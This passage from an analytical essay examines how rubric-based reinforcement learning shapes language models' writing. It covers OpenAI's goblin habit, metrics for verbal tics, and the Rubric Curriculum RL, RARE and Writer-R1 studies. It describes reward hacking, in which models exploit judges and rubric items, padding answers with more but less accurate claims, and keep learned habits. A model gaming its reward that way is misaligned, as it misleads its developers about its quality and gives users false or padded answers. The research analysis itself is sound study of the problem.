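That post describes mostly failed attempts to draw the goblins out. Asked ten times for a favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.5 answered "garden" nine times and never "goblin", while the older GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times. Asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins. The post presents this as evidence against the theory that training on feedback had caused the habit. But these questions were about words and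 fantasy, whereas the complaints were about goblins in metaphors for ovens and software. A commenter asked the same model for a wry sense of humour, then told it that the goblins were welcome, and got them every other turn. A developer who checked for the habit with simple questions could easily have missed it.

Zhao and colleagues tried a different repair, which confines a habit to one prompt instead of removing it. While training the model under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", they penalised any change in how it answered with no system prompt. Goblin mentions under the other prompts dropped from 39.4% to 4.5%, and the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%. A similar method might have let OpenAI keep the Nerdy personality without the habit spreading to other users, but people who chose that personality would still have seen the goblins.

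### Frogs and pigeons

OpenAI set out to reward playfulness and ended up with a list of forbidden creature words. It compiled the list by looking for creatures besides goblins that the model mentioned too often, and found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also checked "frog", but most uses of that word were legitimate.

A count of words could not have revealed this. Software such as Antislop would flag "frog" if users happened to ask about frogs a lot. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as an expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and propose counting unnecessary uses separately. If $N$ is the number of answers, $o_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ contains the word, and $a_i$ is 1 when a reader judges at least one use of it there unnecessary or inappropriate, the two rates are

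$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i o_i, \qquad U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i o_i a_i$$

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 answers mention frogs and five of those didn't need to, while 40 mention goblins and 36 didn't need to. Frogs appear more often, in 0.5% of answers compared with 0.4% for goblins. But unnecessary frogs appear in only 0.05% of answers, and unnecessary goblins in 0.36%. Somebody has to read all 90 answers to find this out, and a list of words is supposed to make that reading unnecessary.

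Without that reading, a filter can remove good answers along with bad ones. In the invented example, deleting every answer that mentions a frog would remove five bad answers and 45 good ones, and a model trained on the rest would have fewer chances to learn about frogs. Even "goblin" belongs in an answer about Tolkien, and "pigeon" belongs in an explanation of the pigeonhole principle.

The instruction in Codex doesn't name frogs, but "other animals or creatures" covers them. Its exception for relevant creatures should still let the model mention frogs when a user asks about amphibians. However, the model has to decide what is relevant, and the original problem was its poor judgement about when a goblin suits an answer.

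### Playfulness and originality

The goblins are limited evidence about originality. OpenAI wanted a playful personality and didn't ask for new ideas. It hasn't published the wording of the reward, so we don't know whether the judge was a person or a model, had a rubric, or saw more than one answer at a time. Part of the system prompt is public, but it described how the model should behave, which may not match what the judge looked for.

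Goblins may also have earned credit because they are conventional. Programmers have long described small creatures living inside their machines. Another commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes an early manual for the Unix operating system, in which a gnome "deep in the system" collects whatever the user types. A judge asked whether an answer sounded nerdy might have rewarded the model for fitting this tradition. In that case the reward was for resembling a type of person, and repetition was a predictable result.

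Someone asking about ovens, though, wouldn't have expected a goblin, at least the first time. Before OpenAI published its findings, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a few human raters liked goblins as "an evocative metaphor" and that training exaggerated their approval. OpenAI doesn't mention raters in its account, but it confirms the rest of his guess, that creature metaphors scored well and training turned them into a habit.

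This gives the self-defeat argument some support where it is weakest, on criteria that name only a broad quality. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the company asked for nothing more specific than playfulness, which a model could have shown through puns, odd comparisons or mock-solemn footnotes. The model still learned to keep mentioning a few creatures, because they had scored well before. The same could happen with a criterion such as "surprising turns", even if its author did not say which turns would count. A reward that shrank as goblins became more common might have stopped the habit early, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its reward shrank in this way.

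## Rubric Curriculum RL and RARE: originality in a training rubric that changes

OpenAI stopped rewarding its Nerdy style only after references to goblins had spread to ordinary conversations. A developer who expects such habits can plan to change the rubric during training, before the model has time to exploit any one criterion. Several research groups tried this in 2026, when there was already good evidence that fixed rubrics go wrong.

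### Winning on the rubric and losing without it

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own fixed rubric. They looked for cases where the judge passed an answer on a rubric item the answer didn't meet, and cases where the judge applied every item correctly but still rewarded a worse answer because the rubric left out something that mattered.

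To measure the first kind, they checked every 25 steps which items the model's answers had newly begun to pass, and asked three leading models whether the answers deserved it. Let $w$ be an item's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training judge has newly passed the item, and $J$ is 1 if all three models reject the pass. The undeserved share of the new credit is

$$E = \frac{\sum w N J}{\sum w N}$$

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the undeserved passes, the item asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. "Turns that are both surprising and appropriate" asks for two things, so a judge might pass a story whose turns are surprising but not appropriate.

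The stronger judge didn't prevent the second kind of failure. When the three leading models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model to its original version on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

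The likely explanation is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and only 8.6% for avoiding something or being correct. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They didn't test fiction, but a rubric item for unique imagery also rewards including something, and a model can meet it by adding images.

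They did find a warning sign for the first kind of failure that takes little compute to measure. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. With a weak judge, this gap stopped closing at about the time the three models' scores stopped improving, although the training judge's scores kept rising. A developer could use this signal to decide when to stop training, or perhaps when to change the rubric.

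### Thirteen criteria, one at a time

Rubric Curriculum RL, the method of Motwani and colleagues, starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. They chose this interval after training several small models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The paper's examples are plot coherence and character development. These are less likely than originality to go stale, but even so, training on either one alone stopped improving the stories overall after about 100 steps.

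In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote eight stories to each prompt. The judge was a copy of the same model that training left unchanged. It compared the stories two at a time on one criterion, and each story's reward for that criterion was the share of the other seven that it beat. If $y_{ij}$ is 1 when the judge prefers story $i$ to story $j$, the reward is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i} y_{ij}$$

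The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally:

| Steps | Newest criterion | Its weight | Weight of each older criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | Prompt alignment | 100% | none yet |
| 100 to 200 | Plot coherence | 50% | 50% |
| 400 to 500 | Show, don't tell | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1,200 to 1,300 | Originality | 50% | 4.2% |

Every comparison has a winner, so the average reward is always one half. A criterion therefore can't saturate in the usual way, even if all eight stories contain the same startling image.

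Motwani and colleagues also argue mathematically for judging one criterion at a time. Suppose originality makes up a share $\alpha$ of a judge's overall preference between two stories. If the stories are fairly evenly matched, an overall verdict gives only about $\alpha^2$ as much information about which is more original as a verdict on originality alone would. With 13 equally important criteria, $\alpha$ is 1/13, so the overall verdict gives about 1/169 as much. The argument depends on the judge being able to recognise the more original story when asked directly, which is doubtful for a small model that has no other stories to compare the two with.

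### What the last item asks for

Originality comes last so that the model doesn't pursue novelty before it can write a coherent story. The item, titled "Originality & Unresolved Mystery", covers whether a story has "fresh ideas, unique imagery, or unexpected developments" and whether it leaves readers curious or reflective.

This is a descriptive criterion, and the word "or" makes it easier to satisfy. A fresh idea is hard to produce, but a model can supply unusual imagery by pairing abstract nouns with household objects. The second question doesn't measure originality, because a detective story with a new solution leaves no mystery unresolved, and a stale ghost story can end with an unexplained knock at the door.

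The judge sees both stories at once, but it compares them only on the listed qualities and gives neither credit for being different from the other. If both end with the same twist, the one that handles it better wins. DARLING, which rewards an answer for differing from the model's other answers, would give both less credit for sharing the twist.

A story doesn't have to be coherent to get the originality credit either. In the last 100 steps, originality counts for as much as the other 12 items combined. A story that beat all seven others on originality and lost to all seven on everything else would score 0.5, which is the average, so training would not push the model towards or away from it. The incoherent Story C from the invented rubric could also score 0.5.

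In practice, the item may have had almost no effect on the model. It was active for only 100 of the 1,300 steps, and those came at the end, when training makes its smallest adjustments. Motwani and colleagues list a 50-step warm-up followed by a cosine schedule. If the schedule ran down to zero at the last step, as such schedules usually do, the size of the adjustments at step $t$ was

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi(t-50)}{1250}\right)$$

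At step 1,200 this is 1.6% of the maximum. Together, the 100 steps with the originality item account for less than 0.1% of the run's total adjustment.

### What improved, and what caused it

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. They found it more interesting and original in 66.1% of pairs and more creative in 66.5%. Their definition of "interesting" included "fresh ideas, unexpected elements, or unique perspectives", which is nearly the same as the training item, so the 66.1% result might seem to show that the item worked.

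But the trained model's stories also won 66.1% of comparisons on plot, 66.3% on development and 65.0% on following instructions. Annotators who liked one story better overall may have favoured it on most of the questions, as Sadler says markers do. The paper doesn't test the effect of the originality item separately, for instance by training one model with it and another without it. The annotators' verdicts therefore show that the stories got better, and the stories may well have become more original, but the verdicts don't show that the originality item contributed to either change.

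Other experiments separate the effect of adding criteria from the effect of comparing stories in pairs. The table gives win rates against the original model on FictionBench, a test developed separately from the training prompts, and on EQ-Bench's creative writing test. GPT-5.2 judged both.

| Training | FictionBench | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, each story marked alone | 57.5% | 61.1% |
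| Fixed rubric, stories compared in pairs | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Growing rubric, each story marked alone | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Growing rubric, stories compared in pairs | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Most of the improvement came from comparing stories in pairs. Adding the criteria gradually gained another 4.3 points on one test and 1.1 on the other, but made little difference without the comparisons. EQ-Bench's chess-style ratings show a larger advantage for the growing rubric, at 1577 against 1195 for the fixed rubric with comparisons. The full method also kept more of the model's variety. The unpredictability of the model's word choices ended at 93% of its original level, compared with 73% after training on a fixed rubric that marked each story separately.

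The planned order of the criteria did not consistently beat random orders. Motwani and colleagues tried three random orders, each with a one-in-13 chance of putting originality last. Models trained with these orders won 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% of comparisons on FictionBench, matching or beating the planned order. On EQ-Bench, their results ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%, compared with 69.3% for the planned order. These results give little support to the idea that a model must learn coherence before being rewarded for originality, although three runs are too few to rule it out.

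They also tested two bonuses. One rewards a story when the model's internal representation of it differs from those of the other seven, which is closer to a comparative criterion than anything in the rubric. With this bonus, the win rate dropped from 73.9% to 60.0% on FictionBench and from 69.3% to 48.9% on EQ-Bench. But on a third test, in which a story must include ten required elements, the score rose from 80.9 to 82.2.

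The other bonus rewards a story that, when given to the model as an example, helps it predict the sibling stories. This conflicts with the first bonus, since an unusual story is a poor guide to the others. With both bonuses, the win rates recovered slightly, to 66.0% and 51.1%. DARLING improved creative writing by rewarding difference, but here the difference was in the model's internal numbers, and a reader might not have noticed it.

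### An envoy named Kael

In one of the paper's two pairs of sample stories, the prompt describes a diplomatic envoy who slips away from official functions on a distant colony to walk the streets alone. The original model's story leaves the envoy unnamed. The trained model's story names her Kael, and one of the colony's three peoples the Kaelith. Both names resemble "Kaelen", which several models overused in Mozo Quesada and colleagues' experiment. Antislop's lists are meant to catch such names, but none of the rubric's 13 criteria mentions names, and a judge that is given two stories at a time can't detect that a name is common.

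The trained model's story resembles the original model's in other ways. One begins "The envoy's boots clicked" and the other "The envoy's boots crunched". Near the end, Kael announces what she has learned: "That division is not a failure. It is a choice." Another criterion in the judge's rubric favoured stories that avoid moralising conclusions, and it had been active for 700 steps when training ended.

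One story isn't enough to judge how original a small model's stories are in general. But this one was chosen to illustrate the improvement, and its world is more detailed than the original's, with bioluminescent tattoos and flowers that change colour with the buyer's mood. A judge looking for unique imagery would find plenty, though a reader who knows other machine-written science fiction would probably recognise the style by the end of the second paragraph.

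### Replacing the criteria that every answer meets

Motwani and colleagues settled all 13 criteria before training and changed only which ones counted and by how much. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, let a language model write new ones as training goes on. They trained another small Qwen model to write scripts for short videos, such as a fairy tale about a chicken with exceptionally long legs. Each request starts with its own rubric of three to eight criteria, which the model in training doesn't see. The rubric then changes as follows:

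1. The model writes eight scripts for the request, and a judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, marks them on every criterion.
2. A program finds the saturated criteria, on which all eight scripts got full marks.
3. GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and replaces up to three of these criteria with new ones, based on differences in quality that the remaining criteria miss.
4. The judge marks the same eight scripts on the new criteria, and the program adds these marks to those for the criteria it kept.
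5. The model trains on the new totals, and the revised rubric stays in force for the next time the request comes up.

In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story got full marks for including the elements the user wanted. GPT-5.4 replaced that item with one about whether the events made causal sense. A script whose final revelation explained the earlier clues got full marks on the new item. Another got zero because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

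Tian and colleagues compared three kinds of replacement. One kind gives credit for a good quality, another gives full marks when a particular flaw is absent, and the third mixes the two. GPT-5.4 then marked scripts for 596 new requests on 12 fixed measures.

| Training | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| Replacements that reward qualities | 74.0 |
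| Mixed replacements | 74.6 |
| Replacements that penalise flaws | 75.8 |

Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each one. A majority preferred the script from the flaw-based method in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed rubric in 13. The other nine pairs were ties or had no majority. The students clearly preferred the flaw-based method's scripts, though they weren't screenwriters.

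Changing the rubric doesn't always improve results. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods of changing it to the same task, and both scored one to two points lower than fixed rubrics of the same type. This may be because those methods can also discard criteria that still distinguish good scripts from bad, while RARE replaces only criteria that every script has met.

The success of flaw-based replacements fits the medical results, where rubrics had put too little weight on what to avoid. When all eight scripts had tied on a criterion, a flaw-based replacement produced different scores 78.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for one that rewarded a quality. Flaw-based criteria also lasted longer. Of those that had shown room for improvement, 24.5% were saturated when the same requests came up again, compared with 34.1% of the others. Describing a good quality comes closer to telling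 the model what to write than naming a flaw, which leaves the model to find its own remedy.

### Would a changing rubric notice a cliché?

One of the 12 measures was "distinctiveness", which concerns avoiding a formulaic treatment and leaving a specific impression. For live-action scripts, it rose from 80.8 before training to 94.3 with a fixed rubric and 97.0 with flaw-based replacements. For stop-motion and 3D animation, it reached 97.4 with a fixed rubric and 99.2 with replacements. The fixed rubric alone brought this measure close to its maximum, which left a changing rubric little room to do better. GPT-5.4 also scored each script separately, so it could have rated many similar scripts as distinctive.

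GPT-5.4 receives all eight scripts when it writes new criteria, and it might detect that seven begin in a lighthouse. But it is instructed to find differences between the scripts, so if all eight begin in a lighthouse, there is no difference to find and the cliché remains. The instructions also forbid criteria that mention details of a particular plot. This stops GPT-5.4 from prescribing a story, but also from writing "the story does not take place in a lighthouse".

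Another instruction, that each criterion must concern something observable in the script, with evidence the judge can quote, is harder to reconcile with originality. A judge can quote a striking image but can't show by quoting it that nobody has used it before, because that depends on other people's scripts. A rubric that follows the instruction would therefore tend to leave originality out. In a classification of 5,273 flaw-based replacements, nearly 60% were about what a scene contributes to the story, how concrete its details are, or whether events move forward.

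Replacing a criterion also doesn't undo what the model has learned from it. At the end of training, Tian and colleagues had the model write new scripts and marked them on criteria that GPT-5.4 had replaced much earlier. More than 90% of the scripts still got full marks on all of those criteria. This is useful if the old criterion rewarded including what the user asked for. But if it rewarded a surprise ending, the model might keep writing surprise endings after the rubric had stopped rewarding them, much as GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins.

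### A new rubric for every request

A rubric can also vary from one request to the next but stay fixed over time. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) had a larger Qwen model write a rubric for each of 19,000 writing requests before training began. The Qwen model proposed 15 to 20 qualities that a good response would need, merged them into five to eight, and described what each level of performance looks like. Also unlike in RARE, the writing model sees the rubric along with the request.

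This is the most open form of teaching to the test, and it raised scores. On WritingBench, which covers reports and advertisements as well as literature, the smaller of two trained models improved from 0.681 to 0.863 out of 1. Its score from four experts, who marked responses without knowing which model had written them, rose from 0.546 to 0.708. When the larger model wrote each rubric in a single step, the trained model reached only 0.766. Writing the rubric carefully therefore mattered a great deal, even though the rubric never changed.

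Tian and colleagues also tested RARE on WritingBench, where it scored 8.34 out of 10 against 8.26 for a fixed rubric. That small gain can't be compared with the much larger one for *Writer-R1*, because the two studies started with different versions of the Qwen model and used different judges.

Neither study reports originality separately on WritingBench. When the rubric writer for *Writer-R1* merges its list of qualities, it favours those that a judge can observe in the response, so originality is again less likely to be kept. If an item such as "uses an unexpected image" were kept, the writing model would read it before starting and could include such an image because the rubric asked for one. Students who are shown the criteria in advance can do the same, but they might ignore the advice, while this model has been trained to follow it.

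### Is the rubric still written in advance?

In Rubric Curriculum RL, the developers write the whole rubric before the first story exists, and the schedule determines only when each item begins to count. The originality item is as open to the self-defeat argument as it would be in a fixed rubric, though the model has less time to exploit the item.

In RARE, the developers write a procedure in advance and leave most of the criteria undecided. GPT-5.4 draws even the first rubric for a request from a comparison of eight scripts that the model wrote before training. Later criteria come from what the model is doing at the time. These criteria follow the work, as Sadler recommended to markers. Kant objected to a rule for original work that exists before the work does, and a criterion that GPT-5.4 draws from finished scripts isn't such a rule.

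However, each replacement criterion almost immediately becomes one written in advance. GPT-5.4 writes it after reading eight scripts, and the judge applies it to those eight and then to the next eight for the same request. Each request comes up only twice in training, so the model has little opportunity to exploit any one criterion. But if GPT-5.4 writes much the same criterion for many of the thousands of requests, the criterion is in effect fixed.

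A teacher couldn't use this procedure to grade essays, because students could fairly complain about losing marks under a criterion the teacher thought of after reading their work. That objection doesn't apply to training a model, so developers can change the criteria whenever they like.

### Who checks the new criteria?

Anyone can read the 13 items of Rubric Curriculum RL in a few minutes and see that the last one mixes originality with unresolved mystery. RARE produces far too many criteria to check this way, since reading the 5,273 classified replacements at one minute each would take about 88 hours. Software checks that a new rubric has the right format and the same maximum marks as the old one, but Tian and colleagues describe no human review of the criteria's content.

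GPT-5.4 writes the new criteria and also marks the final test. If it overrates a certain kind of ending, it can write criteria that reward such endings and then give the resulting scripts high marks. Claude Sonnet 5, a different company's model, and the students also preferred the flaw-based scripts to those from the fixed rubric, so the overall improvement is probably real. But Claude and the students compared two scripts for the same request, which makes it hard to notice a habit that runs through all of a model's scripts.

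The judge in Rubric Curriculum RL has a related limitation. It is a frozen copy of the model that training started from, so it has no record of earlier stories and won't lower its scores as Kael appears in more of them. An editor who read one story from each of 50 different prompts would be much more likely to notice the repetition.
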